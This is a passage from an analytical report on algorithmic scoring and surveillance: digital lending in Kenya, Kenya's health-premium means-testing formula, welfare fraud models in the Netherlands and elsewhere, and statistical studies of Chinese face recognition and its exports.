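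The lender's approvals were random, but the data cover only people who applied again, and borrowers who got into trouble may not have. Applicants also reported their own incomes to a lender they wanted to borrow from. Chen and colleagues got similar results from data that the app collected automatically, though these cover only money transactions and travel, and omit anyone who deleted the app. The Nigerian trial is more reliable evidence of the effect on income, because it did not depend on people applying for another loan.

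In *Is Digital Credit Filling a Hole or Digging a Hole?*, Brailovskaya, Dupas and Robinson (2022) used a score cut-off to study digital loans in Malawi. They found that access to the loans did not harm people's finances on average, but most borrowers repaid late and paid high fees. A short phone lesson about money improved borrowers' knowledge and made them want more loans.

Innovations for Poverty Action's evidence review *The Promise and Harms of Digital Credit* concludes that the average borrower has become a little happier but no richer. It also cites descriptive studies that found rising debt stress, overcharging and abusive debt collection. Both findings can be true, because a trial that measures averages over a few months can easily miss severe harm to a small minority.

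The loans have probably grown larger since most of these studies. According to HapaKenya's *List of CBK licensed digital loan companies in Kenya April 2026* (2026), licensed lenders had made 7.5 million loans worth 133.5 billion shillings by February 2026. The average loan was therefore 17,800 shillings, or roughly 140 dollars, although a few large loans may raise this average considerably.

### Blacklists and loan apps

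The threat that improved repayment in Malawi operates on a far larger scale in Kenya, where lenders report defaulters to credit bureaus. Mwesigwa, Jackson and Csikszentmihalyi (2026), in *Risk, Data, Alignment*, note that by 2020 the bureaus had negative listings for more than 2.6 million people, about 15 per cent of whom owed less than 2 dollars. The Central Bank of Kenya's *Update on the Credit Information Sharing Framework* acknowledges that the bank received complaints about listings that arose from fees on closed accounts. Young job seekers also had to pay for a certificate showing that they were not listed.

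In 2020 Kenya's central bank stopped lenders from reporting anyone to credit bureaus for a debt under 1,000 shillings, then about 10 dollars. It also barred unregulated lenders from sending records to the bureaus, as ITWeb Africa's *Kenya’s unregulated digital lenders must go it alone* reports. According to Mwanaspoti's *Digital lenders stop loans below Sh1,000 on CBK rule*, lenders raised their smallest loans above 1,000 shillings so they could still report defaulters. Someone who needed 300 shillings for medicine then had to borrow more than three times as much or go without.

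Some apps put pressure on borrowers through their friends and relatives. A survey of 23 Kenyan digital lenders by FSD Kenya, which works to widen access to finance, found that customers who accepted the terms allowed the app to share their data with other firms, and that lenders could message people in a customer's contact list to press her to pay. Rules that took effect in 2022 require digital lenders to have a licence and penalise them for shaming debtors (Alushula, 2022, *Central Bank rescues borrowers from fangs of digital loan sharks*). By July 2026 the central bank had licensed 252 of more than 800 applicants (Central Bank of Kenya, 2026, *Licensing of Digital Credit Providers*).

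Fear of such treatment may discourage borrowing by people who could repay. A trial that runs until March 2027 is testing whether online advice, including a guide to borrowers' legal rights, changes the minds of 1,024 women with businesses in Nairobi. The AEA RCT Registry's *Tech-Enabled Interventions to Close the Credit Gap for Women Entrepreneurs* lists house visits and unlawful seizure of property among such women's fears.

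Mwesigwa and colleagues spent nine months among people who build credit scores in Nairobi. Safaricom shares little of its mobile-money data, so start-ups ask customers for permission to read their text messages, then reconstruct their account statements from the payment alerts. One company had collected more than 500 million data points this way. The head of another said its profiles showed whether customers gambled and where they ate. Some start-ups wanted data-sharing deals with betting companies and government agencies.

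The scores can also be wrong for ordinary reasons. One start-up's early model treated people with plenty of money passing through their accounts as likely to repay, but only about a fifth did. Many had loans from five or six lenders at once and did not mind small penalties. An engineer described phone numbers that had passed through six or seven owners, any of whom might have left an unpaid loan. The fieldwork covered only a few firms that agreed to talk, so it can't establish how common these problems are.

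### Refusal, price and compulsion

A private lender can refuse Amina a loan, limit its size and set its price, but it cannot tax her, conscript her or send her to prison. M-Shwari may take a borrower's savings in her M-Shwari account to clear a debt, but not her airtime or mobile-money balance. Borrowers can also escape a firm more easily than a state. Some Kenyans change their SIM cards or borrow from one app to repay another.

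Being refused a loan does more harm when the borrower has no other lender to turn to. In the Malawi trial, only 6.7 per cent of farmers had received a formal loan in the previous year, and one lender had supplied a third of those loans. A shared blacklist can also leave borrowers without alternatives, because one unpaid debt can lead every lender to refuse them. Employers who ask for a clearance certificate extend the penalty to jobs. A Kenyan official said that a listing lasts seven years.

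Firms and states also work from the same records. M-Shwari drew on the government's population database and on compulsory SIM registration. In 2022 the government became a lender through the Hustler Fund, which uses data from phone companies and banks to score people whom ordinary banks consider too risky. New borrowers can get as little as 500 shillings, about 4 dollars. More than 68 per cent of the fund's lending has gone bad, the highest rate in the country. The government's data and legal powers have not been enough to get the money back. This does not prove that the fund's scores are worse than a private lender's, because it set out to serve people whom banks turn away.

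## Audits of scoring systems already in use

A trader can turn down a Hustler Fund loan, but Kenyan law requires her to have health insurance. Since October 2024 the state has based her premium on an estimate of her household's income, which it makes from details such as the home's roof, toilet and radio. In May 2026 journalists published a reconstruction of the formula used to make these estimates.

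### A premium from 43 household traits

Kenya's Social Health Authority replaced an older fund that took deductions from salaries and let informal workers join for a flat 500 shillings a month. According to Africa Uncensored's *SHA's flawed AI system overcharges those with least* (2026), 17 per cent of the workforce has a payslip. The other 83 per cent work in the informal economy, so the authority has no record of what they earn. Regulations issued by the Government of Kenya (2024) require their households to pay 2.75 per cent of the income the authority estimates for them, with a minimum of 300 shillings (about 2.30 dollars) a month. The authority must also use this estimate to identify households too poor to pay, whose premiums the government covers. An overestimate can therefore make a household pay too much or lose the subsidy.

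The method is a proxy means test. A community health volunteer often sits with the family while they answer about 30 questions on a phone, and the authority also tries to fill in answers from government databases. A formula then turns 43 traits into an estimate:

log(income per person) = *a* + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*₄₃*x*₄₃

Each *x* is a trait, such as 1 for owning a radio and 0 for not owning one. Each *b* is the weight of that trait, and *a* is a starting value. Urban and rural households have separate sets of weights. Because the formula predicts a logarithm, each trait changes the estimate by a percentage. A weight of 0.1 on owning a radio would raise the estimate by about 10.5 per cent, whatever else the household owned.

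The formula's weights were fitted by least squares to a 2021 survey of 17,000 households, so it is a trained model, though a clerk who knew the weights could calculate the result by hand with a calculator. The survey measured consumption, but the law bases premiums on income. A family that borrows to eat consumes more than it earns, so even a perfect prediction of its consumption would overstate what it can pay.

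Africa Uncensored illustrates the calculation with an invented couple who farm a small plot in Murang'a County. Owning a phone adds 2,970 shillings to their estimated monthly income, and having an iron roof subtracts 1,710. They earn 11,000 shillings a month, but the estimate is 18,500. At a rate of 2.75 per cent, they would owe about 509 shillings a month instead of 303.

### Rebuilding the formula

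The government published the formula in March 2024 without the list of traits. Africa Uncensored, working with the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and *The Guardian*, asked the authority for the details under Kenya's access-to-information law. The authority did not respond until the Ombudsman ordered it to. In November 2025 it named the traits and the survey but withheld the weights.

The reporters could estimate the weights because they had the same survey. They fitted the formula to 80 per cent of the households and tested it on the rest, Lighthouse Reports explains. It explained 66 per cent of the variation in consumption among urban households and 46 per cent among rural ones. Such models pull estimates towards the average, as the accuracy tests showed.

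The formula overestimated the consumption of 80 per cent of the poorest households and was about right for 16 per cent. It underestimated the consumption of more than 60 per cent of the wealthiest. The exclusion error, the share of the poorest two fifths that the formula placed above that group, was 39 per cent. Among the poorest quarter, it was more than half.

These errors are ordinary for a proxy means test. Random choice would have missed 60 per cent of the poorest two fifths, and the survey formula in Bangladesh missed 48 per cent of a smaller and harder target group. But the two governments use the estimates differently. A wrongly excluded family in Bangladesh did not receive a grant, while one in Kenya gets a bill. If the Kenyan family doesn't pay, hospitals may turn it away or charge it in full.

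The overestimates fell most heavily on poor households that resembled richer ones. Poor families were more likely to be misclassified if they had electricity, lived in a prosperous county, or had a head who had finished secondary school. Poor households made up mostly of women also fared worse. One entry in the survey describes an elderly farmer and his wife who sometimes skip meals. The formula would charge them more than two and a half times the correct amount, partly because they have a covered toilet and a radio and because he spent a year at a vocational school.

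The 80 per cent figure describes estimates, however, and some overestimates do not raise what a family pays. The minimum payment of 300 shillings is 2.75 per cent of 10,909 shillings, so a household that earns 5,000 shillings pays 300 whether the formula estimates its income at 5,000 or 10,000. The harm to that household comes from the legal minimum, which takes 6 per cent of its income.

### The warning before launch

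The authority had hired IDinsight, an international consultancy, to evaluate the formula. Days before the launch, IDinsight reported that the formula was "inequitable, particularly for low-income households". The survey had too many middle-income households and very few from the poorest places, and several economic shocks had hit Kenya since the interviews. IDinsight advised the government to focus on managing the risk in the short term and to give people a way to contest their premiums.

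IDinsight also proposed a different model, which would first sort households into low, middle and high income and then place them in narrower bands. It expected a 7 per cent improvement for low-income households but did not guarantee better results overall. The reporters rebuilt and tested this model, and it put 47 per cent of low-income households in the correct band, compared with 54 per cent for the original formula. The test may be unfair to IDinsight because it used the 2021 survey, which the consultants considered unrepresentative. The authority has not explained which version it uses, though its reply in November 2025 described the original.

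Africa Uncensored concludes that the government designed the system to overcharge the poor. Its evidence of intent comes mainly from David Khaoya, a health economist who helped develop an early version. He said that designers had to choose which mistakes to reduce, and that the government preferred to assess the wealthy correctly. He reasoned that a rich person who gets a low bill will never report it, while a poor person who gets a high one can appeal. An engineer also recalled the government asking whether the model could bring in more money. But any least-squares formula overestimates the incomes of the poor, whatever its designers want. The government chose to launch the system anyway and rely on appeals to correct the results.

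Appeals take time and knowledge, which people struggling to pay for food may not have. Lighthouse Reports' *How Kenya Used a Predictive Algorithm to Transfer Health Costs* (2026) reports that Florence Atieno, who had trouble paying while pregnant, appealed through the automated line, which refused her without giving a reason. The authority has not released figures showing how often appeals fail.

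### The authority's defence

The authority replied on 6 May 2026, two days after the investigation appeared. Its best argument is that the old system took a larger share of income from poorer people. Nairobi Leo quotes its example of a person earning a million shillings a month, who used to pay 1,700, or 0.17 per cent, while an informal worker earning 10,000 paid 500, or 5 per cent. A single rate for everyone is fairer if the authority knows what people earn. At the new rate of 2.75 per cent, the worker on 10,000 should pay the minimum of 300. But if the formula puts her income above about 18,200, she pays more than the 500 she paid under the old fund, which she was also free not to join.

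According to Bosire, in *SHA defends Means Testing Model amid scrutiny over health contributions*, the authority assesses 92 per cent of informal households at 850 shillings or less, with 45 per cent charged between 300 and 500 and 47 per cent between 501 and 850. It offers these figures as proof that the system protects the poor, but they show only what households are charged, not whether the charges match their incomes. The 92 per cent would include a family that should pay 300 shillings but is billed 800, and one that should pay 3,000 but is billed 850. Because the formula pulls estimates towards the average, it would produce many mid-range premiums even in a country with large income differences.

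The authority's other points deserve more weight. It groups households with similar estimates and charges each one the lowest rate in its group, which should reduce overcharging. It uses lists from the social protection ministry to find people whose premiums the government should cover, and it lets people pay in instalments. It also said that some of the questions concerned future modelling and do not affect current premiums, according to People Daily's *SHA defends AI means testing system after exposé* (2026). The reporters responded by again asking for answers to their detailed questions about how the model treats low-income households (People Daily, *Africa Uncensored demands more answers from SHA after exposé*).

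The reporters could not settle these points with a reconstruction, because they had neither the authority's weights nor its live data. If the authority adjusts estimates after applying the formula, the reporters' percentages may be too high. Families may also give wrong answers on the form, by mistake or to lower the bill, and no survey test would reveal this. Old data could cause errors in either direction. A formula fitted to 2021 prices will underestimate incomes in today's shillings unless the authority adjusts it. But, as with old poverty maps, the traits that marked out better-off families in 2021 may since have become common, which would lead the formula to overestimate the incomes of poorer families that now have them.

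Academics at three universities reviewed the reporters' method, and the reporters' R-squared values match those in a working paper by at least one researcher who had worked on the system. Ng'ang'a and Khaoya (2025) wrote about the design of such a tool in *Social protection in Kenya*, but they withdrew the paper in May 2026 and gave no reason in the notice. The main finding does not rely on that paper, because anyone can repeat the test with the public survey.

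The reporters showed that the formula makes large errors, but they did not test whether alternatives such as a flat fee, free cover for everyone or choosing whole districts to subsidise would do better.

### Registered and paying

On 18 November 2026 President William Ruto told parliament that 33.7 million Kenyans had registered with the authority, compared with about 8 million under the old fund in 2022. allAfrica's *What Does It Mean to Be 'On SHA'?* (2026), a guide by the fact-checkers Africa Check, disputes the comparison. Official records for June 2022 list 15.5 million principal members and 14.5 million dependants under the old fund.

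Registration also does not give a household active cover. By 31 March 2026 the authority had registered 30.1 million people, but it counted only 4.78 million active contributors. Of those registered, 16.8 million were principal members, including 12.6 million from the informal sector. Citizen Digital's *CS Duale says 26 million Kenyans enrolled on SHA* reports that the authority's chief executive had earlier put the number of informal payers at 890,000. If that number had hardly changed by March, about one informal member in fourteen was paying.

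High premiums probably explain some of this. Grace, a volunteer who registers people in a poor part of Nairobi, told Africa Uncensored that most of them are billed 650 shillings a month, which for many is a tenth of their income or more. But people may also stay away because they are healthy, distrust the authority or know that it still owes some hospitals money. Separating these causes would require comparing similar households with different premiums, such as those on either side of a boundary between two bands.

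The government has kept the system. In July Ruto announced a plan to drop a means test for university funding, and a senator asked him to do the same for health, as allAfrica's *Khalwale Urges Ruto to Scrap SHA, Restore NHIF After University Funding U-Turn* (2026) reports. The authority began a month of house visits on 16 November to register people and check their contributions, according to allAfrica's *SHA Commences Door-to-Door Nationwide Registration and Compliance Drive* (2026). The visits may help families correct wrong answers, but they also ask people who had avoided contributing to pay.

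### Why most fraud alerts can be wrong

Kenya's formula sets a bill for every household, whereas fraud-scoring systems select a few people for investigation. If fraud is rare, even an accurate system will mostly select honest people.

Suppose 10,000 people claim a benefit and 2 per cent of them are cheating. The system catches 80 per cent of the cheats and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else.

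| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Honest | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 650 | 9,350 | 10,000 |

Only 160 of the 650 flags are right, or about 25 per cent. In general, if *p* is the share of claimants who cheat, *s* the share of cheats the system catches and *f* the share of honest people it flags, the share of flags that are right is

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

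If 10 per cent of claimants committed fraud, 64 per cent of the same system's flags would be correct. With fraud at 2 per cent, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5 to about 1.6 per cent for half of its flags to be correct.

The system still finds about twelve times as many cheats as checking 650 people at random, which would find about 13. How much harm it does depends on what happens after a flag. If an official reviews the file and closes it, the 490 honest people flagged may never know, but if the agency stops payments before investigating, they lose their income.

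An average can also hide who is wrongly flagged. Suppose 1,000 of the claimants are foreign nationals, who cheat as rarely as everyone else. If the system wrongly flags 20 per cent of the honest foreign nationals and about 3.3 per cent of the other honest claimants, it raises 196 false alarms in the first group and 294 in the second. The total is still 490 and the overall rate still 5 per cent, but foreign nationals, a tenth of the claimants, receive two fifths of the false alarms.

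Few agencies publish the numbers needed for this calculation. In 2024, the British campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained such figures for housing benefit claims that a government algorithm had rated as high risk. The Department for Work and Pensions had expected almost two thirds of these claims to contain fraud or error, but reviews found that about two thirds were correct.

### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

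In 2013 the Dutch tax authorities began using a model to score childcare benefit applications by how likely they were to be wrong. The model was self-learning, meaning it changed its own rules as new cases came in. The benefit refunds up to 96 per cent of a low-income family's childcare costs. The state pays it in advance and works out the exact entitlement later, so a parent who makes a mistake can owe a large sum.

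Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) examines the model that the Dutch tax authorities used to detect fraud in childcare benefit applications. The model gave higher risk scores to applicants without Dutch citizenship. An official investigated the applicants with high scores but could not see why the scores were high. The authorities stopped payments as soon as the model selected a family, before anyone had found anything wrong. They also had to recover enough to cover the cost of their fraud-detection methods, which gave them a reason to reclaim as much as possible.

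Families who had made small mistakes, or none, fell into debt, and some lost their homes. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021 and offered victims a fixed sum in compensation. Amnesty International attributes only part of the harm to the model. Much of it came from harsh laws, officials who reclaimed whole years of benefit over minor errors, and ministers who ignored complaints. Families whose files a human investigator had chosen at random would have faced the same treatment.

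The organisation relied on the Dutch data protection regulator's findings and on parliamentary and government documents, not on the model itself. These sources can establish that citizenship was one of the inputs, but measuring how many families the model wrongly flagged, and how much more often this happened to foreign families, would require its scores and the outcomes of the investigations. *What can the EU learn from the Dutch algorithm scandal?* (Thompson, 2024) gives a broader account in which officials used dual nationality and foreign-sounding names as signs of fraud.

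In *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), Amnesty International calls on governments worldwide to ban the use of nationality and ethnicity in fraud scoring. It wants the ban to cover proxies too, because a model can learn to use a postcode or a language test in their place.

### A court, and an attempt at fairness

A Dutch court had already struck down a different system, SyRI (System Risk Indication). It let agencies combine seventeen kinds of data, including tax, benefits, housing, debt and education records, to pick out people who might be committing fraud. The agencies used it on whole neighbourhoods, mostly poor ones. In 2019 the newspaper *de Volkskrant* reported that none of the SyRI projects had found any new fraud.

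Civil-society groups and a trade union took the state to court. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and did not forbid linking records in general. They objected that neither they nor the people affected could check how the system selected anyone, since the state kept the risk model secret to prevent cheating. The state said SyRI did not learn from data, but the court could not verify this and noted that the law would have allowed a system that did.

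Rotterdam, by contrast, let outsiders examine its model. The city had trained it on 12,707 past investigations and used it from 2017 to 2021 to rank about 30,000 people on welfare. For *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (Constantaras, Geiger and colleagues, 2023), journalists could change one of the model's 315 inputs at a time and see how the score changed. Being a woman, having children and speaking poor Dutch all raised the score. Some inputs were caseworkers' opinions of a person's appearance or attitude.

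As with tax audits in Senegal, the city knew whether a person had broken the rules only if someone had investigated her. If caseworkers had investigated single mothers more than other people, the training data would contain more violations by single mothers, and the model would send investigators back to them.

Amsterdam tried to avoid these mistakes with Smart Check, a system that scored new welfare applications. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo, Geiger and Braun, 2025) describes the project. The city chose a type of model that people could interpret, limited it to 15 inputs and left out nationality, gender and age. It consulted outside experts and a council that represents welfare recipients, and the council opposed the project.

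The first version still wrongly flagged people with a migration background more often than others. The team reduced the gap by giving some past cases more weight in training. In 2023 they ran the model on about 1,600 real applications, and it now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation, and the city abandoned it.

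The pilot suggests that removing bias once, before launch, is not enough, though one pilot cannot prove that fair scoring is impossible. Its groups were small, so chance may explain some of the reversal, and the people who applied in 2023 may have differed from those in the older files. The city found the problem only because it tested the model on live cases and compared the model with its own staff, which few of the other agencies in this section seem to have done.

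### When the software only matches records

Some of the most damaging errors came from systems that did not predict fraud. In the Indian state of Telangana, Samagra Vedika combines records from about thirty government databases into a profile of each person. The departments lack a reliable common ID number, so the software matches records by name, address and other details. A rule then disqualifies people from subsidised food if, for example, they own a car.

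*How an algorithm denied food to thousands of poor in India's Telangana* (Tapasya, Sambhav and Joshi, 2024) reports that the state cancelled more than 1.86 million food cards between 2014 and 2019 and rejected 142,086 new applications, all without notice. Some of the cancellations predate the system. One family lost its card because the software mistook the father, a rickshaw puller named Syed Ali, for Syed Hyder Ali, who owned a car. The rule excluding car owners may have been reasonable, but the state applied it to the wrong man. As with the card deletions in Jharkhand, people who lost food had to prove that the record was wrong.

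In 2022 India's Supreme Court ordered the state to check the cancelled cards in person. By July of that year, officials had examined 205,734 of the resulting applications and found 15,471 families, or 7.5 per cent, eligible. That share covers only people who applied again, so it does not show the error rate for all 1.86 million cancelled cards. It leaves out families who had moved, died or given up, and those rightly disqualified who saw no point in applying.

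Britain used an even simpler comparison. Child benefit normally stops when a family has been abroad for more than eight weeks. In a pilot, the tax authority, HMRC, compared claims with Home Office travel records and ended about 2,600 claims by people who had left, saving roughly 17 million pounds. In 2025 it expanded the checks and stopped payments to some 23,500 families.

Many of the parents had only been on holiday. Families in Northern Ireland often fly out of Belfast and return through Dublin, then drive home across a border without passport checks, so the Home Office had a record of their departure but none of their return. Other parents had booked a flight and never boarded it. HMRC had also dropped a comparison with payroll records, which would have shown that many of the parents were still working in Britain. HMRC apologised and said it would check those records again and give parents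 a month to reply before stopping their payments.

No learned model would have been needed to prevent this. Officials had to recognise that a missing arrival record is weak evidence of absence, and to ask before they stopped the money. The cases differ in what the software did:

| System | What the software did | Learned from past data? |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya's premiums | Estimated income | Yes, a least-squares formula fitted once to a survey |
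| Dutch childcare benefit | Scored applications | Yes, and it went on changing while in use |
| SyRI | Linked records and applied risk indicators | The state denied it, and the court could not check |
| Rotterdam and Amsterdam | Scored people or applications | Yes, from past investigations |
| Telangana | Decided which records belonged to one person | No prediction of fraud; the state has not disclosed how the matching works in full |
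| British child benefit | Compared claims with travel records | No |

### Which systems get an audit

The share of audited systems that turn out to be unfair is a poor guide to the share of all systems that are, because auditors did not choose these systems at random. Kenyans had complained about their premiums for a year and a half before the reconstruction appeared, and Dutch parents had fought the tax authorities for years before Amnesty International wrote about the model. Journalists have little reason to spend ten months on a formula that nobody complains about, or to publish their findings if the formula works well.

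Unequal access also biases the evidence. The Netherlands appears so often partly because its cities, regulators and parliament release documents. Amnesty International tried to audit Samagra Vedika but could not get the access it needed. A secretive government can look better than an open one because nobody outside it has examined its model. When officials invite researchers in, as Senegal's tax administration did, audited systems can instead look better than unaudited ones, because officials are more likely to open a system they expect to perform well.

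A public register would let auditors choose systems at random, and the European Union's AI Act provides for one. The Act classifies an AI system as high-risk if public authorities use it to decide who may receive essential benefits and services, or to reduce, withdraw or reclaim those benefits and services. Agencies must register such systems, assess their effects on people's rights and have staff oversee them. People can also ask for an explanation of a decision that seriously affects them.

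These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but that year the EU's institutions agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027. For systems that public authorities are already using by then, the deadline is 2 August 2030, unless they change the design significantly. A ban on some forms of social scoring has applied since February 2025. It covers unjustified treatment based on people's behaviour in unrelated settings.

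The Act does not cover software that only follows rules written by people, so a European agency could repeat HMRC's comparison of travel records without registering it, although data protection law would still apply. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines also exclude some simple regression methods from the definition of AI, so lawyers could argue over whether a European copy of Kenya's formula would have to be registered.

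## Statistical studies of surveillance and repression

Police forces seldom let outsiders examine their systems, as Rotterdam did with its welfare model. Economists and political scientists therefore rely on public sources such as procurement notices, budgets, company announcements and news reports of protests. Most of this research concerns China, which has enough cities and counties for statistical comparison. The research has two persistent weaknesses. Contracts show that the police bought something but not how they used it, and researchers cannot count the protests that people decided not to hold.

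### Buying after a protest

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) combined three sets of Chinese records in *AI-tocracy*. The first lists 9,267 protests, public demands and threats between 2014 and 2020, which software extracted from news reports. The second contains almost 3 million government contracts, including 28,023 that police and other security bodies signed with face recognition companies. In one, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system covering at least 30 million people. The third lists the software that the face recognition companies registered with the government.

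The researchers first asked whether unrest leads the police to buy face recognition. They compared each prefecture (a city and its surrounding counties) with itself in other quarters, after removing nationwide changes. Roughly 18 more reported events of unrest (one standard deviation) were followed by 0.7 more contracts in the next quarter (0.2 standard deviations), against an average of 1.7 a quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher before the unrest, peaked in the quarter after it and then fell back.

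Something else, such as rapid growth, could still cause both the unrest and the purchases. To rule this out, the researchers used the weather, which affects whether people gather but which no police chief controls. Here is how the method works, with invented numbers. During a quarter with protests in much of China, 100 prefectures have dry evenings and average six protests each. Another 100 have thunderstorms and average four. In the next quarter the dry prefectures sign 2.0 contracts each and the stormy ones 1.8. If weather affects contracts only through protests, the effect of one protest is

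(2.0 − 1.8) / (6 − 4) = 0.1 contracts.

The assumption fails if, for example, storms also damage the local economy and leave the police with less money. Beraja and colleagues therefore controlled for local income and government revenue, and the result hardly changed.

The study used a statistical procedure to choose, from 18 weather measures, the combinations that best predicted unrest. The estimated effect was 0.38 standard deviations, nearly twice the simple comparison. This larger figure is less reliable. Weather alone predicted unrest poorly, and predicted it well only when combined with whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. Thunder is also more common in some regions and seasons than in others, so anything else that follows the same pattern could affect the estimate. The procedure also splits the data at random, and the published figure comes from one split. Across 100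 different splits the median was 0.24, close to the simple comparison.

### Whether the purchases reduce protest

Comparing prefectures that own a lot of face recognition with those that own little would be misleading, because police buy more of it where they expect trouble. The researchers instead asked how strongly protest-friendly weather led to actual unrest in each kind of prefecture. Their basic estimate of this effect, in standard deviations of unrest, is

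0.92 − 0.23 × *s*,

where *s* is the amount of face recognition that the local police had bought by the previous quarter, measured in standard deviations above the average. In a prefecture with average purchases, *s* is 0 and the effect is 0.92. One standard deviation higher, it is 0.69, a quarter less. The researchers then replaced police purchases with other things to see whether those made the same difference.

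| One standard deviation more of | Reduction in the weather's effect on unrest |
|---|---|
| Police face recognition | 25% |
| Police face recognition and cameras together | 62% |
| Face recognition bought by other public bodies | 5%, which could be chance |
| Unrest in the previous quarter | 1%, which could be chance |

Cameras without face recognition made no detectable difference. This suggests that the police gained from linking faces to names rather than from recording alone.

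This design partly addresses the problem of uncounted protests by using the weather to estimate how many there would have been. It cannot show whether people stayed at home out of fear or the police had already detained the organisers. The unrest data also come from news reports, so they would miss a gathering that officers broke up before any reporter heard of it. Censorship probably does not explain the whole result, because the pattern was similar for protests, demands and threats, which differ in how sensitive they are.

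The main estimate also has a standard error of 0.12, so the true reduction could be close to zero or about twice the estimate. The margin of error around the police figure is wide enough that the difference between police and other public bodies may be smaller than it appears in the table. The technology was not randomly assigned to police forces, and a force that spends heavily on face recognition may also have better informers, which could explain some of the reduction.

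There is indirect evidence that the police used what they bought. In the year after a purchase, they hired fewer officers and assigned a larger share of recruits to desk jobs instead of patrols. As Han Zhang points out, somebody must still act on an alert, so the desk officers need colleagues on the street. Beraja and colleagues claim only that face recognition supplies part of the state's power to coerce, not that it is the main reason for China's stability.

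### What the suppliers gained

The same study found that after a company won its first police contract in a prefecture with above-average unrest, it released about 10 more software products over two years than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49 per cent. About half of these were for commercial customers, such as shops. One likely reason for the increase is that police work gives a company access to huge amounts of video, which it can use to train other products.

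Companies whose first contract came from a public bank, hospital or school in an equally restless place gained about 10 fewer products. This gap shrinks to four, which could be chance, once the comparison accounts for company size and contract value. Beraja and colleagues consider that adjustment too strict, because money is one of the ways a contract helps a company. They used a trained model to sort products into commercial and government ones, and it agreed with human labels only 72 per cent of the time.

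Police suppliers were 3 to 4 percentage points more likely than the other group to start exporting, a large relative increase because few Chinese companies in this business export. The researchers found no sign that companies without contracts suffered. They conclude that repression and innovation can reinforce each other, contrary to the common view that dictatorships are bad at producing new technology.

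### Arrests and budgets under the Golden Shield

Xu's theory is that better information leads a dictator to arrest more people and spend less on everyone else. He tested it on an older system, the Golden Shield Project, which China's Ministry of Public Security proposed in 1998. The project's first phase linked population databases to identity card scanners in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If someone on a police watchlist for petitioning the authorities booked a train to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the journey. This step used no trained model. A second phase added street cameras, and face recognition came after that.

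Xu compared changes over time in places with and without the system. If police budgets grew by 40 per cent in places with it and 30 per cent elsewhere, for example, he would attribute the extra 10 percentage points to the system. For the first phase, he compared about 40 prefectures that the ministry had praised for completing the work with about 280 others. For the second, he used some 660 counties and city districts that received cameras in three waves, in 2008, 2010 and 2012.

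| Outcome | Difference after the system arrived |
|---|---|
| Spending on public security | 3.6% to 11.6% higher |
| Known political prisoners | About 0.1 more per county per year (average 0.13) |
| Welfare spending | 31 million yuan lower per county |
| Agricultural spending | 10 million yuan lower per county |
| Education spending | No clear difference |
| Hospital beds | 2.4% lower |
| Welfare centres and school pupils | No clear difference |

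The range in the first row comes from two methods. One assumes that the two groups would otherwise have followed parallel paths, and the other assumes that a county's past spending explains why it got the system early. If either assumption is right, the true effect should lie between the two estimates. The lower figures for welfare and agriculture mean that spending grew more slowly than in other counties, as Xu had predicted, not that it fell.

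The result on arrests depends on small numbers. An extra 0.1 prisoners in each of 660 places comes to about 65 a year. The data come from a US congressional commission's database, which lists 4,531 detentions between 2006 and 2017 and includes only cases known outside China. The increase persisted when Xu left out Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang, where arrests are most common. By 2017 the gap between places with and without the early cameras had closed. Xu suggests that by then the police may have arrested most dissidents, or dissidents may have learned to hide, but he could not test either explanation.

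The spending results have other weaknesses. The data end in 2007, only two years after the first phase was complete. A police department that earned the ministry's praise may have been ambitious enough to win a bigger budget without the new system. The figures in yuan probably reflect a few large places. Xu's estimated rise of 29 million yuan in security spending would be an 11.6 per cent increase only in a county that already spent about 250 million, far more than most did.

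Xu uses farm output as a rough measure of what local governments spend on agriculture, and finds that places with cameras produced 5 per cent less grain and 12 per cent less cotton. He argues that street cameras in towns could not have made farm support more efficient, so the decline must reflect lower spending. But the pilot places may instead have been turning farmland into housing faster than others, and his controls for population and industrial output only partly account for this.

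### Selling surveillance abroad

If face recognition helps prevent protest in China, other governments may want it for the same reason. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,636 international deals from 2008 to 2021, collected mostly from company announcements and news reports. China had the most with 250, followed by the United States with 215.

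Compared with its exports of other advanced technology, China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. Chinese foreign aid did not explain the difference, and American sales showed no similar pattern. In a year when an autocracy or weak democracy had one standard deviation more unrest than usual, its chance of buying surveillance AI from China was 7 to 10 percentage points higher. There was no increase in the years before or after, and none in mature democracies or in purchases from American companies. The 7-point estimate is only just distinguishable from chance.

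The data define "deals" and "unrest" broadly. The deals include security equipment that the German company Bosch supplied for a bridge between Hong Kong and Macau, and the unrest includes investigations and expressions of disapproval as well as riots. Company announcements leave out secret sales, although the researchers found that American and Chinese companies did publicise deals with governments such as those of Kuwait and Saudi Arabia.

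Beraja and colleagues also found that, among autocracies and weak democracies, those that bought more surveillance technology from China during unrest saw a larger decline in election quality between 2005 and 2020. Countries that bought from the United States during unrest showed a decline of similar size, though this estimate is less certain. The technology's country of origin may therefore matter less than the government that buys it. The researchers do not claim that the purchases caused the decline. Autocracies and weak democracies also bought more Chinese weapons in years of unrest, so the cameras, the weapons and the worse elections may all be parts of one effort to hold on to power.

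Of 21 countries with above-median imports of Chinese surveillance AI during unrest, one became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 with below-median imports. This is the most striking comparison but also the weakest, because if the imports made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in that direction about one time in nine.

### Cameras, crime and trust

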